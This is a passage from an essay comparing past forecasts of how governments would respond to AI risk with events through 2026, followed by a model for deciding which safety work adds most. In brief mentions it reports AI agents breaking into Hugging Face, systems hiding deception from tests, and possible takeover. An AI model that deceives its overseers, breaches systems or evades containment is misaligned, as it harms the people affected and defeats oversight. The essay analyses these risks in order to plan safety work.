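| 2017 | Yudkowsky: before the end, it will never be common knowledge that people can call AGI imminent and act without looking foolish | Scientists, AI executives and a prime minister warn openly, but Trump called the danger a hoax in September | Too pessimistic about open talk, unclear about common knowledge |
| 2022 | Hobbhahn: until 2030, officials pass no foundational AI laws and long-term risks rarely reach the agenda | Europe and three American states passed laws; Congress debated loss of control but passed nothing | Too pessimistic, except about Congress |
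| 2022 | Hobbhahn: in the 2030s, AI disasters leave the news within days | No comparable disaster, but a smaller incident held senators' attention for ten weeks | Not due, probably too pessimistic |
| 2023 | Barnett: 60 to 90 percent chance of US rules before 2035 that test for deception | No such rules | Not due |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: Washington starts to oversee the leading AI company in late 2027, after a leak | The government forced a model offline in June 2026 | Expected action too late |
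| April 2025 | Manifold: 18 percent chance of a law before 2026 that substantially slows American AI | No such law | Slightly too high, if anything |
| February 2026 | Manifold: 66 percent chance that Congress regulates AI by risk category before January 3, 2027 | No such law | Probably expected too much |
| June 2026 | Manifold: 35 percent chance of binding federal rules for models like Mythos by the end of the year | No such rules | Possibly expected too much |

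### Stories that expected little reaction

A fire alarm tells people about a fire, but it also lets them leave the building without looking foolish. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that there would never be such a signal for AGI. Some leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it with their current tools. Yudkowsky thought that by then it would be too late for an orderly response.

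The scientists' statement of 2023 and Burnham's remarks to Parliament show that people can now warn about AGI without seeming eccentric. But Yudkowsky was writing about common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it's time to act and knows that everyone else knows it. A country whose president calls the danger a hoax is far from having that common knowledge.

Governments turned out not to need common knowledge to act. Three months before Trump's remark, his administration had forced Anthropic to switch off two models because officials feared hackers, regardless of their views on extinction. One reader of the fire alarm essay wondered whether there might be "a way to win that doesn't involve the fire alarm." The events of 2026 suggest there is at least a way to get officials to act without one.

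Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 story, *The next decades might be wild*, describes a more specific scenario, which Schubert found implausible. In the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and someone uses it to create a pathogen and releases it at Dubai's airport. The pathogen kills about 1,000 people before dying out, though a slightly different one could have killed up to two billion. No major law follows, and news coverage shifts to other topics within a week. Other AI systems steal identities and hack computers, causing billions of dollars in damage that the public forgets within days.

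Nothing as bad as the pathogen has happened, so the two men's disagreement is unresolved. The closest test so far is the Hugging Face breach, which led to a Senate hearing. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which studies law and AI, also said at a panel on recent containment failures that these problems had gone from theoretical to urgent "in a matter of weeks." But specialists like Arnold would probably have noticed anyway, so the senators' interest is better evidence for Schubert.

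Hobbhahn's predictions for the years before 2030 are easier to check. He expected officials to be too busy with scams, privacy and discrimination to pass any foundational law. He thought long-term risks would rarely come up because voters had more pressing concerns, and that when they did, the parties would turn AI safety into a culture war. Contrary to his forecast, Europe has passed a foundational law, and members of both parties have sponsored bills on loss of control. He was right that Congress wouldn't pass a foundational law, at least so far, and his prediction that a handful of organizations would audit new models superficially is close to what critics say about outside testing today.

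He was never confident in the details and thought the story worth considering even if only a tenth of it resembled reality. In April 2023 he added that his dates were too late and that many events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030. If he's right about the timing, the claim about forgotten disasters could be tested within a few years.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company. In 2026, the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for defense work. The White House tightens the company's security in early 2027, after China steals a model. The government doesn't set up a committee to oversee OpenBrain until that October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that its newest system is misaligned.

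The real government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, 16 months before the fictional committee, and it didn't take a theft or leak to prompt it. The Pentagon also fought publicly with the company over contract terms, and its head, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, though he said the government would keep using its products for six more months. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that prediction markets gave the designation only a 28 percent chance of surviving in court. This was forceful government action, but it wasn't a response to the danger of losing control of AI.

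*AI 2027* was more accurate about what would motivate the US government, which was mainly national security and competition with China. In its scenario, British testers are not told about OpenBrain's best models. The White House similarly tried to keep new models from British testers in September 2026.

### Bets on new laws

Forecasting sites collect numerical forecasts and settle each question by written rules, which leaves less to argue about afterward. On Manifold people bet play money, and on Metaculus they submit probabilities that the site combines.

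Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* resolved no because the government did not make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's broader question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI, also resolved no. The crowd's last forecast was 1 percent, but that is weak evidence about bias because the deadline was close by then.

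Earlier forecasts are more useful. In April 2025, traders on Manifold gave an 18 percent chance to a law that would substantially slow American AI before 2026. No such law passed, which is consistent with those odds. The odds look worse in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, where in February 2026 traders gave a 66 percent chance that Congress would sort uses of AI into risk categories, with different rules for each. Congress had not done so by December 5, with 29 days left. But very few people had traded on that question, so one trader could have moved the odds a lot.

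After the government acted against Anthropic, traders in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* still gave a 35 percent chance to a new law or a binding agency rule by the end of the year. The government's faster method, export controls on a single company, wouldn't count. RAND's question likewise excluded executive orders and new agency rules under existing law. Forecasts that Congress would do nothing and that officials would take a model off the market could therefore both have been right. A researcher who counted only new laws would record no federal action in 2026, despite the export controls.

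Forecasters also disagree widely about the next few years. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). Six months later, Manifold traders gave an 82 percent chance to testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. The questions differ slightly and opinions may have changed in between, but the estimates are so far apart that it's hard to say what forecasters as a whole expected.

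Barnett turned his forecast about deception into a Manifold question. In February 2026, Manifold listed a nearly identical question at 82 percent, within his range of 60 to 90 percent. No rule in force in the United States requires tests for deception yet, though the SAFE bill could lead to the kind of rule he had in mind.

### Two studies of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why people disagree so much about AI risk, beginning in 2022 with a large tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, including 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters," people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They worked through four stages over several months, with incentives to be accurate and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

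The typical AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of human extinction. The typical superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so nobody could account for the reaction to it.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons among its topics, but not AI regulation, so the results can't show which group better understood how society would respond. Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one question. Superforecasters expected an AI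 to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

The follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants debated online, met in pairs on video calls and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

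The skeptics and the worried group hardly converged. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the public and political response to AI as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another, who went from 25 to 20, said the response had exceeded "my (fairly high) expectations." The third, who went from 21 to 18, had been thinking harder about regulation and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model."

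The third participant had made the mistake Schubert described. But these are only three people, and the third lowered their estimate by just 3 percentage points after correcting the mistake.

### Does trust in society explain the gap?

Rosenberg and colleagues list society's response as one of four main disagreements between the groups. The others are how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

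Skeptics argued that governments are usually good at regulation. One compared people to an immune system that attacks a danger once it does some harm. He also noted a "warning paradox". His estimate of the risk was low partly because safety researchers' high estimates made him expect them to work on the problem. The worried side replied that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change hadn't done enough, and that regulation usually comes after an incident.

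Given those arguments, we might expect the skeptics to have predicted more government action. On most of the policy questions, they predicted less.

| By 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, skeptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Policies linked to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 65% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
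| AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| International safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

These are medians from small groups, and participants spent at most ten minutes on each question except the one about AI regulation. The skeptics' risk estimate stayed between 0.09 and 0.14 percent whatever happened. The worried group may have expected more rules by 2030 because it also expected more alarming AI by then.

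By a rough calculation, disagreement about whether AI will be regulated before 2030 explains very little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The worried group puts the chance of regulation at 36 percent, which, combined with its other figures, implies a risk of about 24 percent. If its members adopted the skeptics' 50 percent, their risk estimate would fall to about 23 percent. Even if they were certain of regulation, it would be 18 percent, still about 150 times the skeptics' final estimate.

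Society's response over the rest of the century could matter more. The worried group's final estimate of 20 percent is about 167 times the skeptics' 0.12 percent. If the four disagreements contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 3.6, since 3.6 to the fourth power is roughly 167. The two groups would differ by that factor if, for example, the worried group thought society's response would fail 72 percent of the time and the skeptics thought 20 percent. Nobody measured how much each disagreement contributed, but it's hard to see how society's response could explain most of the gap. Suppose both sides agreed that the risk would be 40 percent if nobody did anything. To get down to 0.12 percent through society's response alone, a skeptic would have to believe that prevention works 99.7 percent of the time.

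At least one skeptic, "Blake" (an alias), had little confidence in society's response. He put the risk at about one in a thousand but didn't think existing safeguards looked sufficient, and guessed that new ones would be "haphazard and partially effective." His worried partner couldn't see how these views were compatible. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless outcomes that nobody had thought of, most of which people would survive.

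The skeptics' longer-term forecasts also suggest that they weren't relying mainly on good government. Much of their disagreement with the worried group was about when the danger would come. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the skeptics expected AI to displace people in about 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the worried group expected this in about 2045.

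If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, that would test the skeptics' trust in society more directly, and their median estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. They gave such incidents about a 0.2 percent chance, partly because they expected people to respond well to early signs of harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys experts every month in a project called LEAP. Unlike a one-time tournament, repeated surveys could show whether experts keep raising their estimates of how much governments will do, as we'd expect if they had started out with sleepwalk bias.

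### Why the record is hard to read

The resolved questions are less independent than they look. If ten unrelated bills each have a 20 percent chance of passing, there is an 11 percent chance that none will pass. But when the same Congress has to pass all ten, a single obstacle can block them all, so ten wrong forecasts about that Congress may provide little more evidence than one.

Loosely worded questions shrink the record further. Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) asked about laws requiring AI systems to reveal that they aren't human. Forecasters collectively gave this a 23 percent chance, and Metaculus annulled the question in 2024. By then California had such a law for bots that sell things or seek votes, and Europe had passed a broader one that hadn't yet taken effect. Either law could count as a yes or a no, depending on what "in place"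 meant and where the law had to apply.

People can also underestimate society's response because they underestimate the technology, which is a mistake about AI rather than about people. Somebody who expected nothing like GPT-4 before 2030 would have had little reason to expect a summit about it in 2023. *AI 2027* is a better example of sleepwalk bias, because it forecast very rapid progress and still had the government step in late.

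Some forecasters also helped bring about the response they had doubted, as with other self-defeating predictions. Hobbhahn and a member of the AI Futures Project both testified at the Senate hearing in September. If Congress eventually passes a strong law, their earlier pessimism will look mistaken partly because they acted on it.

Correctly predicting whether governments would respond wouldn't show that a forecaster was right about the danger. The worried participants thought it 80 percent likely that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, yet their median risk estimate was 21 percent with or without the requirement. Some may have thought the rule would help but also be a sign that AI had become more alarming. Others may have thought the tests would catch few problems.

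## In which scenarios does extra safety work add most?

Extra safety work adds most in scenarios that are fairly likely, where the work would reduce the danger a lot and few other people would do it. A simple rule combines the three:

value = *p* × *r* × (1 − *k*)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, and *r* is how much the project would lower the risk of catastrophe in that scenario if nobody else did the work. *k* is the project's replaceability, the share of the work that others would have done anyway.

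Suppose a donor thinks a slow takeoff is four times as likely as a fast one, and can fund a project designed for either. Each project would remove one percentage point of risk in its own scenario. Without the donor, companies and governments would do 90 percent of the work in a slow takeoff, but would have time for only 10 percent in a fast one.

| Scenario | *p* | *r* | *k* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
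| Slow takeoff | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0008 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |

The donor should fund the project that prepares for the fast takeoff. A fast takeoff probably won't happen, but that project lowers the overall risk by 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the other project.

The slow-takeoff project becomes the better choice if institutions would do somewhat less. If they would do a share *k* of the work, the project is worth 0.008 × (1 − *k*), which exceeds the other project's 0.0018 when *k* is below 0.775. A donor who expects others to do 90 percent of the work should therefore fund a different project from one who expects 70 percent, even if they agree about everything else. The break-even point also depends on how likely a slow takeoff is.

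| Probability of slow takeoff | Prepare for slow takeoff if replaceability there is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 90% |

Without the AI risk community, perhaps only about 20 to 50 percent of today's response to loss of control would exist. If so, a donor who thinks slow takeoff is 80 percent likely should prepare for it. But the 20 to 50 percent figure is a rough guess that covers only the years up to 2026, and institutions may do far more without prompting as AI becomes more alarming.

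The two projects may also differ in how much risk they can remove. If a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, a project that reduces the risk there by only 0.4 percentage points is worth less than the slow-takeoff project, even if the latter is 90 percent replaceable. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes a similar choice about when powerful AI will arrive. People who think doom is very likely may want to focus on later dates, when the world has a better chance, while people who think it's unlikely may want to focus on earlier ones, because most of the danger they see comes from AI arriving unusually soon.

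The rule also leaves out how good the future would be if people avoided the catastrophe. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. A sudden takeoff in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. If a slow takeoff also made the future worth 50 percent more, the slow-takeoff project's value would rise to 0.0012 and the break-even replaceability to 85 percent. MacAskill and Taylor say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

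### Which problems would others solve?

Replaceability varies widely between problems. A company will fix an assistant that deletes customers' files, because the customers will complain. It has less reason to look for deception that its tests don't reveal. If people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they no longer have much control, there may be no faulty product to fix and no single company to blame. The next table applies the rule to these problems in a slow takeoff, using rough guesses for replaceability and again assuming each project would remove one percentage point of risk.

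| Problem | Replaceability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Visible product faults | 95% | 0.0004 |
| Hidden deception | 60% | 0.0032 |
| Gradual loss of control | 30% | 0.0056 |

On these guesses, extra safety work for a fast takeoff adds more than work on visible faults, but not more than the other options. A donor doesn't have to choose between "slow" and "fast" projects, and could support work on deception that would be useful in both scenarios.

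A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, explains why work on visible faults adds so little. A company will spend on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. Suppose that point comes at $100 million, and a charity gives the company $10 million worth of the same safety research. The company can cut its own safety budget to $90 million, leaving the total unchanged, and spend the savings on more powerful models. The post acknowledges that people who care about catastrophe may still do the work better, and may stop a company from merely hiding a problem.

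Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for work that companies would leave undone. They sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and considered the companies' incentives to pursue each one. They found three neglected areas where they didn't expect the incentives to improve much: deliberately building misaligned models to study them, making groups of AI systems safe, and designing systems that are safe from the start.

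Replaceability can change quickly, though. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies have had an obvious reason to study groups of agents. A donor who relies on the 2024 list today might pay for research that the companies have since begun to do themselves.

*When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that others are less likely to do highly theoretical research than experiments. But neglected work doesn't always add more. If an experiment would remove one percentage point of risk and others would achieve 80 percent of that anyway, doing it still removes an extra 0.2 points. That is more than a theoretical project would add if it removed 0.1 points and nobody else would do it.

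Forethought expects institutions to do best on problems that almost everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It expects them to handle pandemics and wars best, then extreme concentration of power, then damage to people's ability to work out what's true, and the corruption of human values least well.

Estimates of replaceability, like estimates of how many safety staff companies have, depend on what people count as safety work. A commenter told Shlegeris that people who weren't motivated by fear of extinction already did most alignment research. That's plausible if alignment includes getting a chatbot to follow instructions, but much less plausible if it means only methods that might control a system far smarter than people.

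### Should people work on safety now or later?

Other people's work can make a project less valuable even if nobody duplicates it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) considers a problem so poorly understood that it might take ten researchers or ten thousand to solve. It assumes that each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. An extra 100 years of one researcher's time would then help about ten times as much if the total were 1,000 years as it would if the total were 10,000, because it would increase the total by 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

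Cotton-Barratt used this to compare preparing for AI that arrived within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrived in the 50 years after that. He took median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, but that today's research would be 1.5 times as relevant to it and the problem would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable.

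The result depends heavily on guesses from only five people about how much more work the later problem would receive, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. At 1.4, the result falls to 0.46 and preparing for later AI becomes about twice as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that research attracts more researchers. If a field grows by a steady percentage each year, a project that makes it 1 percent larger today will leave it 1 percent larger decades later. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, because the same amount enlarges a small field by a larger percentage. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which favors the early one. But multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives only 0.66, so work on later AI is still about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt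 thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other.

In an essay about takeoff speed, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended aiming technical research at fast takeoff, where other people would do less, but using any wider influence to make a slow takeoff more likely. They thought a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before, by researchers who could see what kind of AI they faced. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent in a fast takeoff and 10 percent in a slow one. Making the fast takeoff one percentage point less likely would then lower the overall risk by 0.2 points, slightly more than the fast-takeoff research project in the first example would. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one is an attempt to make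 a fast takeoff less likely.

Some people have argued for accepting an earlier takeoff in exchange for a slower one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because researchers learn more from stronger systems. That may be true, but nobody can guarantee that an earlier takeoff would be slower. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is a reason to be wary of this trade.

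### Work that money can't hurry

Early research may also turn out to address the wrong problem. In 2014, Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and suggested that specific research done then might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. He thought early effort was better spent on choosing a direction, gaining skills and influence, and recruiting people, since an hour of recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of work.

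Early safety work can make a later institutional response more valuable by directing it toward more important problems. Suppose governments and companies will eventually devote 10,000 researcher-years to safety, and an early discovery redirects 5 percent of that from a useless problem to an important one. The discovery is then worth 500 researcher-years, and it would be worth more if the response were larger. But early work also needs to persuade the people who will run the later research, or they'll ignore it.

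Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason to start early in his reply to Shlegeris. He argued that even someone certain of a slow takeoff should value trying to solve the technical problem now, because nobody knows how long the research will take. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the research will finish too late, however large *N* is. Extra staff may not help either, because some work can't be sped up by adding people.

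Suppose a solution requires ten experiments, each of which takes a year and depends on the result of the one before. If takeoff lasts eight years and institutions start on the first day with unlimited money, they'll still finish two years late. If a small group had completed the first two experiments before takeoff, the institutions would finish in time.

Byrnes gave two further reasons to start safety work early. First, society can favor a safer kind of AI over a more dangerous one only if somebody works out far in advance which is safer. If researchers could prove that the usual approach to AGI can never be safe, it would be much better to have the proof now than in five years. Second, everyone with a supercomputer would have to understand and use the solution. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, and safety researchers also need time to refine arguments, gather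 evidence and write good textbooks.

It's hard to say how much safety research has to happen in sequence. Ord gave the need for sequential work as a reason to start early, but he was less certain of it than of his other reasons because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. AI systems may also shorten some steps, although they can't make a slow institution trust the results.

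When Ord wrote his 2014 essay, surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. Most researchers now expect it sooner, which leaves less time for recruiting and makes today's work less likely to be irrelevant. But Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) still gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He thinks there's about a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord suspects the AI risk community undervalues projects that take five years or more, though he accepts that direct safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it.

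Delaney leans the other way, toward planning for the date by which powerful AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving. One reason he gives is that people can make new plans if AI comes later than they prepared for, but may not have time to if it comes sooner. Forethought advises people who already know the field and can start today to prepare mostly for AI that arrives soon. It advises donors to think more about dates around 2035, because a new organization needs years before it can spend a large sum well.

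Funders who save money for later risk losing it. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that funders should probably be spending more, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency company behind the foundation collapsed that November.

### Three kinds of advice

People who disagree about how institutions will respond give quite different advice, and the rule helps to explain why.

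Shlegeris would look for the parts of the problem that others will miss. If companies are going to use simple versions of a safety method anyway, a researcher can study where that method will fail on stronger systems. This works well if projects differ a lot in how likely others are to do them anyway, and if somebody can predict which ones others will neglect. A researcher who guesses wrong will either repeat a company's work or solve a problem that never arises.

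Barnett would focus on improving rules that are coming anyway. In 2023 he favored careful messages and expert advice over broad public campaigns, because he was more worried about bad regulation than about no regulation. Suppose a testing law has an 80 percent chance of passing and a 30 percent chance of being well designed. It would remove one percentage point of risk if well designed and 0.2 points if badly designed. Raising the chance of a good design to 40 percent would lower the expected risk by 0.064 points, while a campaign that makes the law 5 percentage points more likely to pass would lower it by 0.022 points.

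If the law has only a 20 percent chance of passing, improving its design is worth 0.016 points, less than campaigning for it. Barnett's advice therefore suits Europe, which already has binding rules, better than it suits Congress, which has yet to pass a frontier AI law. The sponsors of the SAFE Act need help with both the design and the campaign.

The pessimists would press for a halt now. They think the technical problem is so hard that ordinary research removes very little risk, which means it hardly matters how replaceable that research is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried group put the risk at 22 percent without an enforced international pause of at least six months and 9 percent with one. If the pause caused that whole difference, a campaign that made it one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.13 points. That is a larger reduction than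 the slow-takeoff project achieves in the first example, but a smaller one than the fast-takeoff project achieves. But a world able to agree on a pause would probably be safer in other ways too, so the pause itself may account for only part of the difference.

Support for a ban extends beyond people who expect AI to arrive very soon. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that a ban on superintelligence and a US-China treaty on it were both possible. The forum post on equilibrium also recommends funding political campaigns and research into how countries could verify a treaty, since AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for either. According to the post, technology companies may respond with more lobbying, but they would have trouble canceling out the effect because people don't trust them.

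### When everyone expects others to act

If everyone relies on others to do safety work, the work may not get done. Suppose ten donors each give $1 million to a safety project, and if any one of them left, the other nine would make up the difference. Each donor can correctly conclude that the project doesn't need their money, but if all ten withdraw for that reason, the project gets nothing.

A public forecast can have the same effect. Suppose others would do 95 percent of the work for a slow takeoff if nobody counted on them, but each percentage point in a published forecast of their effort leads them to relax and do half a point less. If forecasters publish 90 percent, others will do only 50 percent. Donors who believe the forecast will prepare for a fast takeoff, as in the first example. But the slow-takeoff project is now worth 0.004, more than twice as much as the fast-takeoff project.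 Only a forecast of about 63 percent would stay accurate after publication, and at that level donors should prepare for a slow takeoff.

Visible progress on safety can also make people relax. The post on equilibrium compares society's safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming incidents lead to more safety work, which reduces incidents, so people worry less and do less safety work. The effort settles at whatever level seems adequate to the public, which may be too low if AI systems are hiding their faults. Research that only prevents small, visible incidents might therefore add little in the long run.

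The author concludes from this that companies should perhaps not yet use some methods for restraining untrustworthy AI systems, so that weak systems can cause warning shots while they're still unable to take over. The author doesn't know when systems will become able to take over, but says it could be soon. Warning shots can also do serious harm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach had limited consequences but that similar behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A safer way to get the same benefit is to demonstrate failures in controlled tests and publish the results, as long as people take them seriously.

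AI companies might also respond to better safety methods by moving faster. A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* points out that this can happen only if they are holding back for the sake of safety. A company already going as fast as it can can't speed up in response, so faster development doesn't offset the benefit of extra safety work. That was a fair description of the industry for years, but it's a little less accurate now that Anthropic has delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait, because better safety methods could give the company a reason to shorten both.

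Schubert warned in 2016 against treating sleepwalk bias as a reason to do less about existential risk, partly because so few people were working on it. Many more people work on AI safety today, but the stakes are the same.

Uncertainty about how institutions will respond is also no reason to delay safety work. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts agree that it may well not erupt. A donor who hears that institutions will probably deal with AI risk would make the same mistake by ignoring the chance that they won't.
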